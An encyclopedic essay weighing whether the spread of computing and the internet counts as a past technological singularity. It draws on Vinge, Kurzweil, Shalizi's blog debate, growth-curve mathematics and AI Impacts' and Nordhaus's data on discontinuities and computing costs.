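# Whether the spread of computing and the internet was an earlier singularity

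## What a technological singularity is supposed to be

A technological singularity is a supposed turning point at which technical change becomes so fast or so alien that human affairs cannot continue as before. Most people who use the term expect machines more intelligent than humans to bring it about in the future. A few writers hold that it has already happened, and some of them identify it with the spread of computers and the internet. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what they mean by "singularity". Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in use.

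### Origins of the idea

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a quantity grows past every finite limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. Physicists borrowed the term for the centre of a black hole, and writers on technology borrowed it in turn.

The historian Henry Adams had the idea of a technological singularity before it had that name. Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable* that Adams looked at how quickly coal extraction doubled and in 1904 proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general. He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

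The word "singularity" first appears in this connection in an obituary of John von Neumann, one of the designers of the early computers, written by his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live, which gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". That sentence is the only record of the conversation. Later authors often print it as von Neumann's own statement, but it is Ulam's paraphrase and doesn't indicate who said what.

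In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), von Neumann wrote that technological evolution was still accelerating, and he called progress in communicating information "explosive". But the crisis he foresaw was geographical. He reasoned that human reaction times and habits fix how long most activities take, so faster technology had mainly enlarged their scale. Political and economic units had grown until the earth's size began to limit them. The forces he had in mind were nuclear energy, automation, better communications and control of the weather. He wrote that nobody could say when or how the crisis would end.

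In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

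Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, combined Good's feedback loop with Ulam's word "singularity". *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and named four routes to it: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

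Vinge did not think fast progress alone qualified as a singularity. He thought von Neumann had been talking about normal progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential. Without it, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He described a world in which the singularity fails to arrive. Hardware stops improving in the early 2000s because nobody can automate the design work, and people are left with very powerful computers, none of which ever wakes up. They would probably look back on the period as a golden age. Vinge also considered the power of the internet "vastly underestimated", and wrote that every improvement in people's access to information is in some sense an increase over natural intelligence. He treated the network as a route to the singularity, but did not say that it was one itself.

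The best-known version is that of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so quickly and profoundly that it irreversibly transforms human life, and people merge with their machines. He based this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that progress keeps speeding up because each stage of evolution, first biological and then technical, supplies the tools for the next. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twentieth century contained about 20 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000 and the twenty-first will contain about 20,000. Many readers overlook his concession that, from a mathematical perspective, "there is no discontinuity, no rupture", and growth rates stay finite throughout.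 He attributed the apparent break to the limits of the people observing it.

### Four senses of the word

Sandberg found that most uses of the term "singularity" fall into three groups: accelerating change, a prediction horizon and an intelligence explosion. Economists and forecasters add a fourth, based on growth. The differences matter for claims about the past because computing might have been a singularity in one sense but not another.

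- Accelerating change means that technology feeds on itself, so that each period brings more change than the one before. This is Kurzweil's sense, and roughly von Neumann's.
- A prediction horizon is a point beyond which people living before an event cannot foresee what follows it. Vinge's discarded models belong here.
- An intelligence explosion is Good's loop, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones again.
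- A break in economic growth is a lasting jump in the speed at which the world economy doubles. In Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, the doubling time falls from 15 years to about one, over a transition of perhaps a decade. The same post treats the singularity as the second half of the information technology revolution, which would make the computing of recent decades the first half.

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an artificial intelligence theorist writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained why these senses cannot be combined. He sorted singularity thinking into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

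The core claim of the Accelerating Change school is that people expect about as much change as they have already lived through, and so expect too little. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, so future inventions can be dated fairly precisely. The core claim of the Event Horizon school is that minds smarter than human ones will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable. To predict the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue, for example, a person would have to play as well as Deep Blue. The core claim of the Intelligence Explosion school is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that, as in a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and progress runs at the speed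 of transistors until it meets physical limits.

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims are contradictory. Suppose a forecaster takes Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles about every 18 months, and extends it past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to make a prediction about 2099. The forecast contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim, under which nobody can predict a world run by such minds. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, under which progress would by then have far outpaced the old trend.

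It is easy to make the same mistake when looking backwards. Decades of regular improvement in computer chips are evidence of accelerating change, but that regularity made the chips easy to forecast, which is the opposite of a prediction horizon. The chips may still have had unpredictable effects on society, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

The senses also don't specify how long a singularity lasts. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff", which is over in a very short time, from a "soft takeoff", which takes years and whose beginning and end people might dispute. If a singularity has already happened, it must have been a soft takeoff, because everyone would have noticed a hard one.

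### Growth curves and the missing "knee"

Much of the argument about acceleration concerns the shape of the growth curve, and three shapes are common. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last. S-shaped, or logistic, growth starts out like exponential growth and then levels off as it approaches a limit.

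Three quantities could all start at 1 and reach about 2 after ten years. The exponential one keeps doubling every ten years. The hyperbolic one takes ten years to double the first time, five the next, two and a half the time after that, and so on. The S-shaped one has a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.8 |
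| 19 | 3.7 | 20 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 4 | no finite value | 3.9 |
| 40 | 16 | – | 14 |
| 60 | 64 | – | 39 |
| 80 | 256 | – | 72 |
| 100 | 1,024 | – | 91 |

The hyperbolic column ends because its doubling times (ten years, then five, then two and a half, and so on) add up to only twenty years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 20. Mathematicians call this a singularity. The exponential and the S-curve don't have one, and they are almost impossible to tell apart for the first twenty years.

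Sandberg gives a compact way to see what separates the exponential from the hyperbola. Let X be the stock of knowledge, and suppose it grows at the rate

X′(t) = g·X^φ

where g is a positive constant and φ (phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential and X is finite at every date. If φ is greater than 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date. The hyperbolic column above is the case φ = 2. Population models supply one mechanism: more people have more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and each effect strengthens the other. Nobody expects the infinity itself to arrive. Sandberg's point is that such a formula may describe events well for a while and then break down, and that the approaching breakdown can signal a change of regime.

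Ed Felten wrote in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, on Princeton's CITP Blog, that virtually nothing real grows this way and that he knew of no theoretical reason to expect a literal singularity in machine intelligence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that human population once grew at 0.001% a year, then at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, and that economic output shows the same pattern over the long run. He agreed that output has grown only about exponentially since 1950. His examples are enough to refute "virtually nothing", but the faster-than-exponential growth he describes mostly happened before the computer.

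Popular accounts often give the exponential a special point too. Kurzweil wrote that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, shortly before it turns explosive. A steady exponential has no such stage, because where it seems to take off depends on the range plotted. When the exponential column is plotted up to year 100, it seems flat until about year 60, when it reaches 6% of the graph's height. When it is plotted up to year 200, it seems flat until about year 160, again at 6% of the height, and the earlier take-off is too small to see. The web essay *The Singularity is Nonsense* makes this objection by arguing that an exponential looks similar to itself at every point, so no point on it can be singular.

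The physicist Theodore Modis argued in *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011) that every exponential in a real growth process is the early part of an S-curve. Unlike an exponential, an S-curve has a scale of its own, set by its ceiling, so it can have a knee. Modis places the knee no higher than about 13% of the way up. In the table, that point falls just before year 40, when the S-curve has begun to lag visibly behind the exponential. A knee of this kind counts against a singularity, because the growth that follows eventually levels off. Kurzweil accepts that single technologies follow S-curves but, as Fisher and Severini explain, he holds that each gives way to a steeper successor and that the whole series adds up to continued exponential growth.

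### How computing spread

Engineers built the first electronic computers in the 1940s, including Colossus for Britain's wartime codebreakers and ENIAC for the United States Army. Researchers at Bell Laboratories made the first working transistor in December 1947, and transistors gradually replaced the vacuum tubes used in early computers. In 1955, von Neumann described computers with up to 10,000 tubes that worked for long periods with only a few errors a day or week.

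The first message over ARPANET, the American research network that grew into the internet, was an attempt to log in to a distant machine on 29 October 1969. The system crashed at the letter "g" (Webb 2000). Kurzweil recalls that in the mid-1980s the internet had only tens of thousands of nodes, and many people doubted it would ever become important. But the number of nodes was doubling every year, a rate that multiplies it by about a thousand in ten years. Tim Berners-Lee proposed the World Wide Web in 1989 and opened it to the public in 1991. Apple's iPhone, released in 2007, became the model for later smartphones.

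Just over 1 billion people, 15% of humanity, were online in 2005, according to figures from the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in El Comercio's *Marcan un hito* (2026). The share passed a quarter in 2009 and a half in 2019. IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026) gives the ITU's latest estimate as 6.3 billion people, or 76%. Another 2 billion remain offline, and use ranges from 93% in high-income countries to 32% in low-income ones.

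The number of users and the power of the machines have followed different curves. According to Felten, Moore's law produced about 33 doublings of computing capacity in fifty years, a roughly ten-billion-fold gain that closely matches steady exponential growth. The share of people online grew by about 14% a year between 2005 and 2009, by 7% a year over the following decade, and by less than 3% between 2025 and 2026. Its growth is slowing along the upper part of an S-curve, as the growth of any share must when it nears 100%. Does the spread of computing and the internet, which has taken some eighty years so far, count as a singularity in any of the four senses: accelerating change, a prediction horizon, an intelligence explosion or a break in economic growth?

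## The argument that the singularity has already happened

Most people who say that the singularity has already happened date it before the computer. A much-discussed example is a short blog post by a statistician, Cosma Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*. Shalizi wrote that the singularity has happened, that its usual name is the industrial revolution or "the long nineteenth century", and that it was over by the end of 1918. He listed six things that people expect of a singularity and wrote "Check" after each one:

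- Technology grows exponentially but unpredictably, so that even geniuses cannot extrapolate far ahead.
- Human life changes massively and disorientingly, from its ecology to its ways of thinking and its social organisation.
- The age-old limits of space and time disappear.
- People embrace the fusion of humanity and machines.
- Vast, inhuman systems appear that process information, communicate and control.
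- Those systems keep expanding and draw in more and more of the world.

The inhuman systems he meant are markets and bureaucracies, public or private. He described them as "ceaselessly calculating", though he did not think they were intelligent in the way people are. He called the idea a "semi-crank pet notion" and was partly asking why science fiction keeps placing in the future something so visible in the past. More than twenty blogs and one academic journal took up the idea. The editor Patrick Nielsen Hayden (2010), in *Awaiting the owl*, reposted the full text on the blog Making Light, where it drew 145 comments.

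The economic historian Brad DeLong (2013) agreed in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* that the singularity has already happened. When he later reposted the piece, he dated the "real singularity" to 1776–1914. He argued that before about 1800 an economy looked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning, but that since then changes in how people make and use things have driven the rest of history.

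In an editorial for *Postscripts* magazine, the science fiction writer Terry Bisson argued that the singularity happened during his mother's lifetime. She grew up in a small Kentucky town thirty miles from the nearest city, which her family visited once a year by overnight steamboat. She knew of the tenor Enrico Caruso only from a weekly newspaper until she heard him on a record. Then came the telephone, the radio, the car and television, and in middle age she flew to New York in three hours for her son's wedding. Near the end of her life, on a night drive past the neon signs of the town bypass, she asked "What happened here?", and Bisson's answer is that it was the singularity. He describes change as an S-curve that began 500 years ago with print, steepened slowly until the 1850s, rose sharply around 1900 and is now flattening. He thinks people of his own generation will die in the world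 they were born into.

Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) includes a character who dates the singularity to the start of the internet. In the chapter "Router", first published as a magazine story in September 2002, Pierre is a human mind running as software on a miniature starship. He says the singularity happened at eleven in the morning, US east coast time, on 6 June 1969, when the first packets passed between two of the machines that ran the early internet. Since then, he says, everyone has lived in a universe "impossible to predict from events prior to that time".

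Even Pierre may not mean it, since a moment earlier he called the singularity "the rapture of the nerds" and then, when pressed for a date, said it happened four years ago, when the ship set out. His crewmate Su Ang puts it in the 2010s. Boris, another crewmate, says it has not happened, because it would take an infinite rate of change and a future that earlier beings could not predict. The narrator sides with none of them, setting the scene in "the last megasecond before the discontinuity", or less than twelve days before it, and the part of the book called "Singularity" begins two chapters later. The SF Encyclopedia counts the rebuilding of the solar system as one vast computer among the novel's singularity events. Pierre's ARPANET date is also historically wrong, since the network's first message was sent nearly five months later.

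### The argument in premises

Behind these statements lies a common argument:

1. Any episode with certain features is a singularity.
2. A past episode had those features.
3. Therefore a singularity has already happened.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. Applying the argument to the internet also requires that computing itself had the features. For computing to be *the* singularity rather than one of several, no earlier episode can have had them.

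Shalizi and Bisson both support the view that a singularity has already happened, but their accounts count against the idea that it was computing. Shalizi's singularity ended about a quarter of a century before engineers built the first electronic computers. Bisson's dates overlap with computing. The night drive took place twenty years after Elvis Presley's death, in about 1997, so Bisson's mother lived to see the computer, ARPANET and the web. But he doesn't credit them with any of the change in her world, and he treats the internet as a refinement of the telephone and television.

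### Shalizi's features applied to computing

Computing might still count as a singularity if it added something that industry, markets and bureaucracies had not already done. Shalizi requires growth that is exponential and defeats extrapolation. Computing power grew exponentially, but too predictably to meet the second condition. Only the uses people found for the machines were hard to foresee.

Industrialization most clearly outdoes computing in how much it changed daily life. DeLong points out that typical people farmed, herded, spun, dug and built through all of earlier history, and that in the richest cities only a small and shrinking minority do so now. Most of that change came before computers were common. In the United States, agriculture employed about 41% of workers in 1900 and about 4% in 1970. On ecology, one of Patrick Nielsen Hayden's commenters observed that "the Cloud" is a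 lot of servers, joined by cables and running on fossil fuel, and so is almost as tied to material limits as a coal-fired railway. Computing has a better case for having changed how people think, since they now look up facts, routes and one another on a screen.

The telegraph had already removed most of the delay in long-distance communication. A ship took more than a week to carry a message across the Atlantic, and from 1866 a cable carried it in minutes. That change separated communication from transport. The internet later made such messages almost free, opened them to anyone with a connection and added pictures, sound and film, which was a large practical gain for most people.

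Computing adds most to the fusion of people and machines, of which Shalizi gives no nineteenth-century example. A factory worker who kept pace with a loom left it behind at the end of the shift, but a smartphone goes everywhere with its owner and takes over some of the work of remembering and navigating. Vinge thought this kind of "intelligence amplification" was a much easier way to reach superhuman ability than building an artificial mind. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test then in existence. But a phone is still an accessory, and one commenter on Making Light drew the line between technology inside the body and technology that people merely carry or wear.

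Computing changed who does the work in the systems that calculate and control. In Shalizi's markets and bureaucracies, people do the calculating, and he remarks that the systems treat even these people as expendable. Computers took over much of the calculation. Software now approves loans and sets prices, but largely for the same banks, firms and government offices. These institutions also tended to expand well before 1918. In *The Singularity Is Over*, J. W. Mason endorsed Shalizi's list almost word for word, but preferred to call the market system "capital". The internet has since reached three-quarters of humanity, along routes that trade and government had largely opened.

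By this checklist, computing continues the industrial transformation and strengthens a few of its features, especially the closeness of people and machines. If 1918 is too early an end date, computing might count as a late phase of the same event. A reader of Mason's post replied that the industrial revolution is in some sense still happening, for example in China. DeLong's 2013 text also extends well past his later date of 1914. He describes a first stage from 1750 to 1870, which opened up the possibilities, and a second from 1870 to 2010, which set the patterns for the future and includes the whole history of the computer up to then. He called the new world only half made, since just 10% of people lived in countries with average incomes above $20,000 a year.

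The political scientists Paul Musgrave and Daniel Nexon (2013), in *Singularity or Aberration?*, raised a different doubt about the second premise. They left open whether the nineteenth century was a singularity, in which industry permanently changed how politics, culture and economics relate to one another, or an aberration, in which the world's political and economic centres moved for a while to Western Europe and its offshoots. But DeLong's evidence about work does not depend on which region leads, and industrial methods have spread well beyond Europe, so at least the economic part of the change looks permanent.

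### The missing superintelligence

The first premise is the weaker one. Shalizi lists effects that people expect from a singularity, but an event can have those effects without being a singularity. Nothing on the list requires the superhuman intelligence that Vinge considered essential. Shalizi substitutes markets and bureaucracies for Vinge's superhuman mind, and he himself says they are not intelligent in the ordinary sense.

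Stross made this objection when he joined the discussion on Making Light. He wrote that the singularity, in Vinge's original sense, is the emergence of a human-equivalent artificial intelligence that can repeatedly upgrade itself. He compared its importance to that of the origin of DNA-based life, because humanity would no longer be driving events. Another commenter, Russell Letson, argued that even farming and writing did not change the fundamentals of human nature, whereas people could no more understand a true singularity than a gear can understand an amoeba.

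Commenters defended the argument in two ways. One, albatross, described markets and bureaucracies as a kind of artificial intelligence confined to one domain. They handle certain problems far better than any single person, which is why presidents and executives who overrule them often make things worse, but they can also fall into feedback loops that wreck an economy. If organisations count as superhuman minds, Shalizi's list can include superintelligence, but organisations are much older than the computer. Another, rm, thought that Vinge's singularity would never happen, so there was no point in reserving the word for it. The dispute is therefore partly about wording. Shalizi can call the industrial revolution a "singularity", but doing so is no evidence about whether Vinge's event will occur.

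A post on the Text Patterns blog of The New Atlantis objected that a singularity people can fail to notice, or can debate whether it occurred, cannot be the one that believers hope for. This is a fair point about believers but a less convincing one about history, because people at the time noticed that something extraordinary was going on, though they didn't call it a singularity. Henry Adams worked out his law of acceleration in 1904, and Nielsen Hayden quotes an aphorism in which Nietzsche says that nobody had yet dared to draw the thousand-year conclusion from the press, the machine, the railway and the telegraph.

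### Too many singularities

Many readers of Shalizi's post agreed that the singularity had already happened but dated it differently. In Patrick Nielsen Hayden's comment thread, Eric K chose Gutenberg's movable type, because cheap books stopped knowledge from fading between generations. Others proposed the Roman Empire, the cities of Sumer 5,000 years ago, the beginning of farming and the switch from RNA to DNA as genetic material. Another commenter, Evan, compared history to ice that is heated until it melts and later boils, with new rules after each change. He expected dozens of such changes, most of them prehistoric, and thought the industrial revolution looks bigger than the rest only because it is more recent.

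Several of them relied on the same test as Bisson, which is whether the change made the world unrecognisable to a person from before it. Alter Reiss applied it at length, arguing that a hunter from the Middle Palaeolithic who woke up in the Upper Palaeolithic would be amazed by dogs and spear-throwers, but would find a familiar life of small bands and seasonal migration. A hunter moved from the Mesolithic to the later Neolithic would meet cities, herds, bread, beer, armies and priests. After that the intervals shorten, and a Mycenaean Greek would have been lost in imperial Rome. Because so many changes pass this test, passing it is not enough to make computing, or any other change, *the* singularity.

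Shalizi's list is stricter than his readers took it to be. Farming changed human life as much as industry did, but it did not abolish distance or join people to machines. Printing spread ideas, but they still travelled no faster than a horse or a ship. Most of the other proposed episodes match only the item about massive transformation, and only the industrial era matches all six items at all well. The objection is therefore stronger against Bisson than against Shalizi.

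Some of these longer lists include computing. Andrew Plotkin counted six transformations, each of which replaced the human race with a new and more powerful one: language, agriculture, writing, the Renaissance, the industrial revolution and "the Computer Whatever-It-Is". Another commenter, heresiarch, suggested how such episodes might arise. Each technology follows its own S-curve and makes more than one further technology possible on average, but some lead to dozens and many to none, so change comes in clumps. Farming was one clump and industry another, and heresiarch thought that computing "very well might be a third". This is the best argument in the thread for counting computing, because it describes something that researchers could measure, but it makes only the modest claim that computing is one episode in a series.

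Remus Shepherd defined a singularity as the point when one person can muster as much power as the rest of humanity. He wrote that communication began to reach this point with radio in the 1930s and finished with the internet, and that calculation was nearly there. Plain arithmetic is now well past that threshold. If all eight billion people did one sum a second, an ordinary phone would still outpace them. Yet nothing in particular happened when machines crossed the threshold. Since a capacity can pass it without society changing at the same moment, the definition identifies milestones in computing but doesn't show that any of them was a turning point for society.

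### Whether the curve has flattened

Bisson leaves computing out because he thinks the curve of change has already levelled off. He writes that the Saturn V rocket was "in the Wright Flyer", the iPod in the wind-up gramophone and the internet in the telephone on the wall. Mason also sees a slowdown. He wrote that by "any reasonable metric", which he didn't name, the past half-century had seen slower innovation than any fifty-year period since the end of the eighteenth century. If he is right, that slow period covers nearly the whole history of computer networks up to 2010, which would count against calling their spread a singularity.

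Bisson does not apply his standard evenly. If the internet is only a refinement of the telephone, then the telephone is only a refinement of the telegraph, and the car is only a refinement of the steam carriage. By that reasoning, the curve flattened before his mother was born. His dates don't quite fit either. He says the curve has flattened since her death, but the Saturn V and the Boeing 777, two of his examples of mere refinement, both flew while she was alive.

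He also argues that computers only store and calculate, and so "will never tell us anything that we haven't told them to tell us". This claim was already doubtful when he wrote it. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that mathematicians had failed to solve for about sixty years. People had given the program the axioms and the question, but not the answer.

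### Whether anyone foresaw the network

Pierre's criterion is the prediction horizon. If nobody could have predicted the networked world from events before 1969, there should be no good forecasts of it from before that year, but there are at least two.

In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground rooms and know thousands of others but hardly ever meet them. They see, hear and lecture to one another through a worldwide machine, which also brings them music and food. Forster wrote the story as a warning, long before electronic computers existed. He described a way of life without explaining how the equipment would work.

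J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, who each ran the American defence office that paid for ARPANET at some time, predicted in *The Computer as a Communication Device* (1968) that within a few years people would communicate more effectively through a machine than face to face. They expected online communities to form around common interests instead of common location, and worried that being online might become a privilege of the few. They also suggested, half in jest, that the network would end unemployment because everyone would be busy debugging its software.

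Other writers foresaw the speed of change but not its direction. The critic Damien Broderick (2012) describes a 1952 essay, "Where To?", in which the novelist Robert Heinlein plotted a "curve of human achievement" for 1900–1950 and extended it towards 2000 along four lines. One soon flattened, one slowed and two kept climbing. Heinlein complained that people relying on common sense stubbornly prefer the flat one. Yet in his early novels, as albatross noted on Making Light, rockets improve exponentially while computers stagnate.

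These examples show that Pierre was wrong to say "impossible", but they don't show that the internet was easy to foresee. The forecasts by Forster and by Licklider and Taylor stand out because later readers knew what to look for, and a fair count would include the forecasts that failed. Unpredictability also wasn't new in 1969. Heresiarch pointed out that Columbus's voyage ruined any forecast of world history made in the decades before it, but that what people had learned at school stayed about as useful as before. Heresiarch therefore preferred to measure change by how quickly an education goes out of date.

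Bruce Cohen, who opened the discussion, thought the horizon had been gradually moving closer. He guessed that forecasts a century ahead stopped working in the eighteenth century, while those ten years ahead still worked in the middle of the twentieth. For him, the important change came some time in the last three centuries, when the horizon shrank to less than a human lifetime and people lived to see how badly their education had prepared them. On his account, computing may have brought the horizon closer, but there is no reason to expect a sudden break in 1969 or at any other date in the history of computing.

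## How to tell a discontinuity from fast growth

A discontinuity is a departure from the earlier trend of a measured quantity. Fast growth alone doesn't qualify. A savings account that has always paid 50% interest grows quickly, but anyone who knew the rate could have predicted this year's balance long ago. Finding a discontinuity in the history of computing requires comparing each advance with earlier progress.

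### Jumps, changes of rate and changes in kind

A jump in level is a sudden gain, after which growth may continue at its old rate. Suppose engineers have been doubling the speed of computers every 18 months. One year they build a machine a hundred times faster than the last, and then they go back to doubling the speed every 18 months.

A change in growth rate involves no such step. If the doubling time shortens from 18 months to 12, computers become about 1,000 times faster in ten years instead of 100 times. The difference is small in the first year, when speed rises by 100% instead of 59%. The growth rate can also rise continuously. *Jolting Technologies* (2025), a paper on acceleration in AI, distinguishes growth whose rate is itself accelerating from other growth that outpaces an exponential, such as C(t) = t·e^(kt). That curve pulls away from e^(kt), but its growth rate, k + 1/t, falls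 over time.

A change in kind replaces one way of doing something with another, as when people moved their records from paper and film to digital memory. It can come with a jump or a change in growth rate, or with neither.

A break in a technology can also come years before the break in its social effects. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic opened in August 1858, but Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took 16 hours to send, and the cable failed within weeks. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018) links the effects on markets to the lasting service that began in July 1866. The delay was much longer for electricity, which went on sale in the 1880s. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) traces a marked acceleration in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to factories organised around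 electric power.

Smooth progress in a technology can also have sudden effects. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of the aeroplane. Aircraft improved step by step from 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic non-stop until 1919. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners, so the record for crossing the ocean jumped, although aircraft themselves had made no comparable jump. An internet connection that gets steadily faster can likewise become good enough for video within a single year.

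### Measuring a jump in years

Grace and her colleagues measure a jump by how many years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same gain. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example with linear growth. A quantity had been growing by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago, and it now stands at 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

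For exponential growth with a doubling time of T years, the same calculation is

jump in years = T × log₂(new value ÷ old value) − years elapsed

If a quantity doubles every 18 months, a hundredfold gain normally takes about 6.6 doublings, or ten years. A hundredfold gain overnight therefore puts the quantity ten years ahead of its trend. If the gain takes one year, the jump is nine years, and if it takes ten, there is no jump because the quantity has only kept to its trend.

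AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred years "large". It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough to show that the new value was well outside it. The researchers normally assume a trend is linear or exponential, and adopt a new, faster trend only after two surprising gains in a row.

Measuring jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate makes it hard for a fast-improving technology to produce a large one. If a quantity doubles every 50 years, an overnight hundredfold gain puts it about 330 years ahead of the trend. If it doubles every 18 months, a hundred-year jump would require it to grow by a factor of about a hundred billion billion. The absence of large jumps in computing therefore partly reflects how quickly computers were already improving.

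The method can also miss a change in growth rate. Suppose the doubling time shortens from 18 months to 12 and researchers take a reading every year. Each year then brings as much progress as 18 months did at the old rate. Each reading is only six months ahead of expectations, so none counts as a jump. Grace looked for such changes separately and found a fairly sharp one in 15 of the project's trends. In 14 of those, a sharp change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

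### Telegraphs, cables and computers

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. The researchers found 63 events that together produced 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, but only ten of these events produced a jump that was both large and robust. The ten include the first great Egyptian pyramid, nuclear weapons and the Atlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, but no computer or computer network.

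| Quantity | Period examined | Jumps of more than ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1492–93 and 1841–1928 | 1493 (1,465 years), 1858 (2,085 years), 1866 (1,335 years) |
| Data rate times distance, all technologies | 1840–2015 | none |
| Data rate times distance, optical fibre only | 1975–2000 | none |
| Total data capacity across the Atlantic | 1956–2018 | none |
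| Rating of the best chess program | 1984–2018 | none |
| Errors in an image-recognition contest | 2010–2012 | none |

The huge figures for the telegraph depend on the length of the message. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* uses a 140-character message, a length the researchers call somewhat arbitrary. Grace points out that at the speed of the 1858 cable, a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The measure also excludes messages over land, where the telegraph was already in use, and the researchers expected such a narrow measure to make a jump more likely. They did not thoroughly vet their data, and they did not look beyond 1929, so the result does not cover email.

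Later communication technologies brought much smoother progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) tracks how much data a link can carry multiplied by the distance it covers. Optical fibre was 27 years ahead of an exponential trend, but accelerating growth fits the earlier data better, and fibre was not a substantial jump above that trend. AI Impacts also suspected that its data left out the best copper cables and the earliest, poorer fibres, and that the real difference when fibre arrived was probably no more than a factor of two, or about six years of progress. Capacity across the Atlantic grew unusually fast between 1996 and 2001, then stagnated for about 15 years. AI Impacts suspected that the investment boom in internet companies caused both. Since January 2023 the page has carried a warning that it contains uncorrected errors, though AI Impacts thinks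 they probably don't affect the conclusion.

The project cannot show how common jumps are in general, because Grace and her colleagues looked for them where people had suggested they would be. Trends in product features, such as the height of a building, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while trends in all other measures averaged 0.7. The three trends that came closest to measuring value net of costs had none, but that is a small sample and such trends are hard to measure. None of the 38 trends tracked the cost of computing.

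### The falling cost of computation

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2007), has the longest record of the cost of computing. It covers 253 devices, from early calculating machines to modern computers. Its unit of computing power is the speed of a person working by hand who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. After inflation, a calculation in 2006 cost about seven trillion times less than one done by hand in 1850.

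Nearly all of that gain came after the early 1940s. Nordhaus looked for the year that best divides the record into two trends and got 1944, although the years on either side fit almost as well. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) continues the work to 2022. The table gives the fall in cost before and after the break, including the newer figures. Both papers use logarithmic rates, which the table converts to ordinary percentages.

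| Period | Source | Yearly fall in cost | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Nordhaus | 0.6% | about 115 years |
| 1945–55 | Nordhaus | 36% | 18 months |
| 1955–65 | Nordhaus | 35% | 20 months |
| 1965–75 | Nordhaus | 30% | 23 months |
| 1975–85 | Nordhaus | 19% | 39 months |
| 1985–95 | Nordhaus | 52% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | Nordhaus | 46% | 14 months |
| 2000–05 | Coyle and Hampton | 36% | 19 months |
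| 2005–15 | Coyle and Hampton | 19% | 40 months |
| 2015–22 | Coyle and Hampton | 3% | about 21 years |

The break of the 1940s is a clear change in growth rate. Nordhaus calls it a discontinuity, but his regression allows only the slope of the line to change at each date, so it can't detect a jump in level. His medians allow a rough check. The typical machine of the 1940s was about 94 times as fast as the typical machine of 1900–39, while the cost of computing was lower by a factor of only about 3.6. Speed was about 165 years ahead of the trend of the preceding decades and cost was about 90 years ahead, after subtracting the roughly 24 years between the two groups. Measured against the longer trend since hand calculation, the leads were only about 90 and 33 years. The periods being compared are too long to show whether the gain came in one step, and Nordhaus warns of large errors in the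 estimates before 1945.

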